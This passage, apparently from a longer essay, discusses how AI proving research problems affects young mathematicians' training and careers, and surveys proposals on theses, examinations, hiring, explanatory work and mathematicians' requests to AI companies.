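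Some mathematicians have moved to AI companies. Ken Ono told Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it* that he had several offers and chose to work in Palo Alto with a former student, Carina Hong. Their company, Axiom, announced the prime gap bound of 212. Two days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Ono spoke to about 150 students, postdoctoral researchers and professors at Berkeley. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes their anger when he told them that they might be graduating into a profession that "might not even exist". Ono left after a long academic career, so his move is weak evidence of what people without one will do, or whether companies will want them.

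An undergraduate in pure mathematics told Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor who makes videos about AI and mathematics, that they felt "completely at an utter loss" about a career and even the meaning of life. The student asked whether academic mathematics would still have room for passionate people who are not the brightest in the field, and whether AI would surpass people at research within five to ten years. Lozano-Robledo published the message with permission in *What should we tell our students?* (2026) and summed up his advice as "Keep calm and carry on studying math."

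He admits that nobody knows the answers, and that the future looks less secure to someone without a permanent post like his. He is hopeful partly because he thinks AI companies exaggerate what their models can do by keeping quiet about failures. That criticism was reasonable in early October, but it has been less reassuring since AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

He worries most that mathematics may lose an entire generation. Students who planned a year ago to pursue a doctorate are now considering careers as far from mathematics as law, and they have to decide before anyone knows what work AI will leave for mathematicians. Mathematics as a whole could lose its beginners even if good questions remain, as the study of foliations did in Thurston's time.

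## What could replace the lost problems?

Most proposals for training mathematicians alongside AI date from the autumn of 2026, so hardly anyone has had time to try them. They come mostly from people with permanent posts. Brandenberger and colleagues point out that the Fields medallists and other famous mathematicians who have led the debate can speculate safely because their jobs are secure. In September, 24 mathematicians met at Harvard to draw up recommendations on doctoral programmes. Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers took part in a panel, but none of them were among the 24 (Harvard Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI*, 2026).

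A beginner who works on an apprenticeship problem learns technique and judgement, meets specialists, and gets a publication. A proposed replacement can provide one of these without the others. Whether a proposal is feasible also depends on who would have to act, since a department can change its own examinations but cannot decide what an AI company works on.

### Litt's two futures

Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk in August called "The End of Mathematics". It described a future in which AI is far better than people at mathematics, but human understanding stalls because of how universities and journals work, and mathematical progress might stall too. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) expects mathematicians to avoid this future, but thinks it will plausibly happen if academic mathematics doesn't adapt.

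Litt thinks mathematicians have two goals: to produce and understand good mathematics, and to produce good mathematicians. Like Tao, he sees proved theorems as an imperfect measure of success, which AI has weakened. If departments keep hiring by this measure, they will favour people who publish AI proofs quickly over people who take the time to learn from them.

In Litt's positive scenario, which assumes the same AI, a machine proves the theorems mathematicians care about, explains them beautifully and asks good new questions. People would still have to study the answers to understand them, and there would be far more to study. Litt therefore expects mathematicians to be needed more than ever, provided that human understanding is what we value. He wants to preserve learning seminars, chance conversations and students knocking on a professor's door, but he worries that people, including himself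 in the past, have tried too hard to save present institutions exactly as they are.

Machines can do the same things in both futures, but institutions reward different things. Mathematicians can therefore solve part of the problem themselves, though the people who pay them would also have to value understanding, as Litt's condition requires.

Litt also warns departments against responding by rewarding skills at which AI is arguably still weaker than people, such as building theories, asking questions and explaining, because models improve faster than universities change. The same concern applies to several of the other proposals, which would give beginners work that AI may soon do well.

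### Training with and without AI

Etingof and Gerovitch, both at MIT, expect problem solving to decline as professional work but to remain essential as training. They recommend courses in the style of Alekseev's *Abel's Theorem in Problems and Solutions*, which leads readers through a long series of problems to a proof that no general formula using roots solves equations of degree five. In such courses, AI could provide hints, clarifying examples, and problems that reveal what a student hasn't understood. The experiments on hints and answers give some support to this, as long as students actually ask for hints.

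Their most far-reaching suggestion is that a doctoral thesis "need not contain the first proof of anything". Its originality could lie in ideas, methods, questions, connections or synthesis. For example, a student could work out which step in OpenAI's proof of the bound of 186 keeps the method from getting below 100. That would require learning the estimates well enough to change them and finding out where they fail, which seems to be most of what Stadlmann learned from her first problem. If a company lowered the bound again in the meantime, the student would still have a thesis, with more material for it.

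The student would miss the experience of working for a year without knowing whether there is anything to find. A thesis like this would also do little to help the student get a job until employers changed what they look for. Still, a department could allow one now, and what the student learned would remain useful even if AI became able to write the same thesis.

Etingof and Gerovitch also want graduate study to put less emphasis on early specialisation and quick publication, and more on breadth, communication and judgement, through seminars, reading groups and advanced courses. But less early specialisation might mean fewer results like Stadlmann's. She reached 240 partly because she had spent years on estimates that few people understood. Etingof and Gerovitch do advise students to master some subjects, but students would have to fit both breadth and mastery into the same few years.

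For research itself, Etingof and Gerovitch propose a small laboratory led by a faculty member. The group brainstorms without AI while students take notes, and the leader then asks an AI system to respond to the notes. Different students study and check different parts of the response. The group then discusses it and writes up the resulting ideas in a shared document, which members keep revising with comments from each other, the faculty and AI. They think this arrangement would suit anyone from high-school pupils to doctoral students, and they would judge it by how much the participants develop as well as by the mathematics.

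The order of work is sensible because people think about the problem before the AI is consulted. The leader does the consulting, so beginners aren't tempted to ask for an answer too early, at least during meetings. The laboratory, which is still only a plan, would also give beginners regular conversation with a specialist and with each other, which a student working alone with a chatbot lacks. It may be less good at teaching them to persist when they are stuck, since somebody else in the room can usually suggest the next step.

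Examinations are easier to change. Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, recommends keeping the existing tests, oral examinations and thesis defences and adding tasks that assess mathematical judgement, by which he means the ability to decide whether a claim, proof, analogy or research direction is sound, useful and properly justified. An oral examiner might ask where a proof uses one of its assumptions, what breaks without it, and what the student would try next. If the student had written about Zhang's theorem, the examiner could ask why Zhang's estimates need smooth moduli, which would be hard to answer for someone who had only checked the steps.

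Glickenstein would also require a thesis committee to approve any use of AI, and students to disclose it and verify the results independently. Etingof and Gerovitch likewise want oral examinations alongside supervised written ones, and say the purpose is to get better evidence of what students know, not to prevent all cheating. Universities have long used oral examinations, so this is the least speculative part of the programme. But an examination can only show whether students have judgement, which they still have to acquire, presumably by working on problems.

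Testing students too much is risky. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a dialogue about the future of mathematics departments, argues that students early in their training need chances to ask questions and make mistakes without feeling that every conversation is an exam.

Students also need access to good models if their training depends on them, and many early-career researchers now pay for that themselves. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes the release for a report by the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, whose priorities include education and skills, access to AI capabilities, independent verification of results and the way institutions assess research. The Academy expects people to remain essential for identifying promising questions, supplying key ideas and judging whether AI results are reliable. Beginners have traditionally developed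 these skills by doing the technical work that the Academy expects AI to take over, so education may be the hardest of its priorities to meet.

### Other evidence of ability

A new kind of thesis will help students only if somebody hires them afterwards. Etingof and Gerovitch describe the present system as an "ownership culture", in which mathematicians compete to prove a theorem first and turn the credit into jobs and prizes. They think AI has made this culture unsustainable, and that committees should instead look for deep and broad knowledge, sound judgement, independent vision and the ability to communicate. To find these qualities, committees would rely much more on talks, interviews, long conversations and letters from people who know the candidate well.

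Interviewing candidates at length about their papers would restore much of the information that papers have lost. A candidate who doesn't understand their own paper will have trouble discussing it for an hour with a specialist. Further improvements in AI wouldn't matter much, because the committee would be assessing the person rather than the theorem. But a department with hundreds of applicants can't talk to all of them at length, and will probably still use papers to decide whom to invite. Personal contact also favours students whose supervisors know the right people, while a solo paper used to let an outsider compete.

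Mathematicians disagree about how much a paper should count in the meantime. Etingof and Gerovitch would value a theorem equally whether or not its author had heavy AI help, while Guo would give no credit for anything standard AI could reproduce. A third suggestion is to give more weight to AI-free papers in promotion and tenure decisions. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) attributes this suggestion to a mathematician named Weinreich and rejects it, partly because anyone who cares about the applications of mathematics can't ignore what AI discovers. It also isn't clear whether an AI-free paper could cite a result obtained with AI.

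Weinreich's rule would do most to protect beginners who want to learn by working unaided, but nobody can check that a paper is free of AI. Guo's rule would discourage beginners from working unaided. The equal treatment that Etingof and Gerovitch want is the easiest to apply, but by itself it would reward whoever used AI to publish the most, so it depends on committees reading candidates' work and talking to them.

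The most detailed advice to departments came from a second Harvard meeting in October, which brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from valuing the first proof of a result above all else, especially if AI tools could produce that proof with little work. It also recommends that departments credit exposition, new questions, formalisation, community projects and other contributions, and suggests that they could ask applicants for explanatory videos or other evidence that they can communicate.

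Two of its recommendations would help with problems that young mathematicians already have. One is that departments should value the expertise gained from an independent proof or meaningful partial progress, "including when AI-generated work overlaps these contributions". A student who spent two years on a problem and was beaten to the result by a week could then still show an employer what those years had produced. The other is that, during the transition, departments might accept research statements that omit future plans, so that applicants don't have to reveal their best ideas to strangers.

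Departments can adopt both without waiting for anyone else. The first requires them to trust that the student worked independently, and the obvious check would be a conversation with the student about the work. Harvard CMSA acknowledges that many of the changes may increase the burden on faculty for a time. It doesn't want AI to become compulsory, and asks mathematicians to maintain ways of contributing without it.

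### Explaining, repairing and asking

If companies keep releasing hundreds of proofs that nobody has read, beginners could help make sense of them. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, explains why this work would build understanding as well as tidy up the proofs. Like Thurston, he thinks people have to rebuild an argument for themselves before they understand it, and he sees this as the reason doctoral students write dissertations.

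Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, spent years working on the sphere-packing problem that Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal for solving. He would have liked to solve it himself, but her solution gave him and others many new things to work on. He describes open problems as invitations. A mathematician who takes one up benefits from other people's guidance, and in return helps them understand the solution and suggests further problems if possible. Current AI often doesn't help others in this way. It tends to produce cryptic, poorly motivated proofs full of unnecessary complications, which can be very unpleasant to work through.

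That unpleasant work could still teach a beginner a lot. The result should resemble what Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, calls a "motivated explanation", which answers the question of how anybody would think of an idea. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving academic credit for such explanations. A proof about prime gaps might begin by defining an admissible tuple. A motivated explanation would first try a set of shifts that doesn't work, such as 0, 2 and 4, and introduce the definition only when the reader can see a need for it. It may start with a wrong idea if people would naturally make that mistake.

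To explain the proof of 186 in this way, a student would have to find out what goes wrong without dense divisibility and why the obvious repairs fail. The student would then know where one method stops working, and specialists would have a reason to read the explanation. This is closer to an apprenticeship problem than most proposals are, and there is plenty of material.

The obstacle is that mathematicians, as Cohn says, get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one, though he expects this to change, perhaps quickly. Sanderson says Timothy Gowers spent about half his working time for some five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a collection of explanatory articles by experts. Gowers said that people with a Fields Medal feel freer to do something different. A postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract lacks that freedom. Sanderson, whose own career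 and funding don't depend on what universities reward, admits that someone in his line of work has an obvious bias in favour of explanation. He also concedes that judging an explanation is more subjective than checking a proof. To judge one, he asks whether the reader can see where each new idea comes from.

Cleaning up the existing literature could also give beginners work. Etingof and Gerovitch describe a "big cleanup" of errors, gaps, obscure arguments, incompatible conventions and results rediscovered under different names. Like the hems that apprentice tailors sew, these tasks are small and real, and they benefit others. Some, such as finding out whether a gap in an old proof is serious, would teach a student a good deal, while others would be clerical.

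The sphere-packing project shows that formalisation can train people well, and that AI can quickly take over the work. People are still needed to design the shared libraries that later proofs build on. Harvard CMSA wants subject experts to guide this work, but beginners don't yet have that expertise.

Posing questions seems safer at first. In *The Future of Mathematics*, Avigad (2026) thinks that the results AI now produces easily would have been respectable publications a year ago, so mathematicians should attempt harder problems and think bigger. AI has solved open problems mostly by combining available techniques, and he doubts that this will answer every interesting question. People also decide which questions matter to them. His example is Bernhard Riemann, who in 1853 offered his adviser, Carl Friedrich Gauss, three topics for a lecture. Gauss reportedly picked the one Riemann had prepared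 least. The lecture introduced the general idea of a curved space, and Einstein relied on this geometry decades later. Avigad argues that no system trained by rewarding successful outcomes could have judged Riemann's choices, because the benefits took too long to appear and were too spread out.

*Research profiles and the mathematical landscape* (2026), a proposal for how mathematicians might work with AI, asks students to learn the mathematics around a proposed problem and determine whether it has any substance. That would train their judgement of what is worth trying, but someone with experience would have to tell them when they are wrong.

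AI will probably get better at all of this work. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, recommends that companies have their models rewrite each proof with a friendly introduction and precise statements, since models can already improve a first draft substantially. The group acknowledges that the result may fall short of what a good mathematician would write. Etingof and Gerovitch used ChatGPT to improve the exposition of their essay.

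AI's ability to write good explanations matters less for learning than for careers. A student learns from explaining a proof even if a model could have explained it better, just as students learn from exercises with known answers. But once good explanations are easy to produce, another one adds little to mathematics and is weak evidence of the submitter's ability. Employers who start rewarding written explanations today may face the same problem they now face with theorems. Asking candidates to explain the proof at a blackboard would be a more reliable test.

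### What mathematicians ask of AI companies

On 5 September, days after the prime gap race, Tao proposed that companies compete to be first to announce a new mathematical insight rather than a solution. In that race, OpenAI could have published its observation about dense divisibility and left others to work out how far it lowers the bound, which would have been a good incremental problem for a young number theorist.

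It would also have been an easy one for a rival company. Tao's proposal works only if most companies follow it, and they have little reason to, because nobody can rank two insights the way anyone can compare 186 with 188. It might still improve how companies write up their results.

The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has made more specific requests. Its nine members include Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about an external advisory board, but they agreed with the company to form an independent, unpaid group instead. The group's first task was pressing because, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published on 21 September, a model the company had begun training on 28 August had already solved more than 100 long-standing problems.

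AGMAI asked mathematicians for advice on releasing such results and received over 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September. A week later, OpenAI released its large collection of manuscripts and said it had drawn on the recommendations.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's response on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Will continue, because it considers such tests important for developing tools for scientists |
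| Put results in a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and is exploring alternatives |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing used |
| Report how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the number of problems attempted |
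| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Published Lean versions of many proofs, with more to follow |
| Pay for work on understanding the results, without directing it | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Public pressure had some effect within a week, mostly on requests that OpenAI could easily grant. The failure counts should help supervisors judge which problems are still safe to assign. Funding could help beginners more, if it paid for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers to spend a year on a proof, as well as for experts to attend conferences. AGMAI wants existing nonprofit institutions to decide how to distribute the money.

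Most of these requests concern what a company does after solving a problem, which is too late for a student who was working on it. EconoTimes' *Terence Tao Says OpenAI Math Release Disrupted Junior Researchers' Work* (2026) reports that, according to Tao, the October release disrupted some junior researchers' projects. AGMAI also asks companies to document how they came to use AI on each problem, which might at least reveal whether a company had acted on a rumour, and so make it more careful.

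Keeping AI away from some problems, as Tao suggested in July, would protect them for students before AI solves them, but nobody can enforce it. AGMAI has no decision-making power at any company, and OpenAI has declined AGMAI's broader request to stop testing private models on advanced problems. Even if every company agreed, individual subscribers could still try a reserved problem, as Sharifi did with the prime gap bound, and a published list would make such problems easier to find.

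Juhász objected on Proofs and Prompts that reserving problems delays knowledge. This objection is strongest for famous problems, which would be easy to list and watch, but reserving them would protect few beginners. The minor questions that supervisors give to students are the hardest to reserve, because there are so many of them and most are known to only a few people.

An informal norm may be more realistic. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, which opposes the planned event at Caltech, says that mathematicians mentor students and take care not to scoop each other at the last moment, and accuses AI companies of ignoring such practices. Research groups and supervisors could extend this custom to AI by agreeing not to run a model on a student's problem without asking. The custom has worked among people who know each other and expect to meet again, but it won't bind companies or strangers.

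Students can also try to avoid sharing their ideas with companies. *Hostages* (2026) suggests that mathematics departments install their own language models, which they could train on local information and run independently of commercial ones. A student could then discuss an unfinished thesis without describing it to a potential competitor. The department would have to pay for the hardware and would probably get a weaker model, and a company might still find the same problem by itself.

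### The case that more mathematicians will be needed

Changes to training are of little use if there are no jobs for the people who complete it. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Amit Sahai (2026), a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, expects the need for mathematicians to grow. As an undergraduate, he knew students who gave up on research because others understood new ideas so much faster. He thinks AI will soon make all mathematicians feel slow in the same way, but that they shouldn't give up. He imagines many research groups with steady funding, each spending a term or a year using AI to help them understand one set of ideas from an AI system.

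Sahai argues that society has a practical interest in this. Suppose an AI system designed a fusion power plant that produced a terawatt of electricity using new principles. Experience with earlier plants would be little guide to its safety. A mathematical guarantee would apply only to a model of the plant, so people would have to understand the model, the evidence for it and the uncertainties to decide sensibly whether to build the plant. He calls the people who could do this a "deployable intellectual reserve".

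One objection is that AI will make each mathematician so productive that fewer will be needed. Sahai replies that deep understanding takes people time, however good their tools are. This answers the objection if somebody insists that humans understand every important result, but it doesn't show that governments or companies will insist on that or pay for it.

Etingof and Gerovitch similarly compare mathematicians to a fire department that society maintains for emergencies. They add that people can keep expertise at this level only by constantly exercising it. If so, a government that wanted such a reserve would have a reason to pay students to work on problems that AI had already solved or could solve in an afternoon, because it would be paying for the students' competence rather than the theorems. This may be the most valuable part of the argument for beginners. In the longer version of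 their essay, Etingof and Gerovitch also point to teaching posts, endowments that universities can generally use only for mathematics, and mathematics graduates' good record of finding work outside universities.

Loh (2026) goes further in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* He observes that no intelligent species has ever handed control of its future to a much less capable one, so people can't count on staying in charge of AI far more capable than they are. He argues that if an industry commits itself to helping humanity flourish, advances in AI will create more jobs in it than there are people to fill them, and the shortage will eventually force AI to slow down. These jobs depend on that commitment, which mathematicians can make for their own departments, but an employer content to let AI run unsupervised creates none. Payroll data on young workers also don't yet show a shortage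 of people in occupations exposed to AI.

One speaker in *The Dialectical Theorem* hopes for much greater demand for mathematicians, and the other calculates what that would require. If AI cut the labour behind each piece of mathematics to a tenth, a twentyfold rise in demand for mathematics would double the total work, but a fivefold rise would halve it. Nobody knows which rise is closer to what would happen, and the first speaker concedes that the outcome depends on demand.

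Sinisa Slijepcevic, a professor at the University of Zagreb and the founder and chief executive of Cantab Pi, is just as optimistic but would let incremental problems go. His *Letter to young mathematicians* (2026), written with help from Claude, urges them to embrace AI and to protect their unpublished ideas by using it in controlled environments. Mathematical culture has rewarded people for choosing problems they could solve in a reasonable time, but he thinks they now need to ask much bolder questions.

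His example is the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's September proof applied to a fluid under an outside force, and on 20 November he described the version without a force as wide open and seemingly very far from solved. A week later, *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026), a draft plan for Dutch mathematics, listed both versions among the problems that people had resolved with substantial help from AI. Slijepcevic thinks the question of how fluids governed by these equations behave in general is more important. That question may well remain open after several more models have been released. But he says mathematicians don't yet have the language or the conjectures to state it properly, so a first-year doctoral student would hardly know where to begin.
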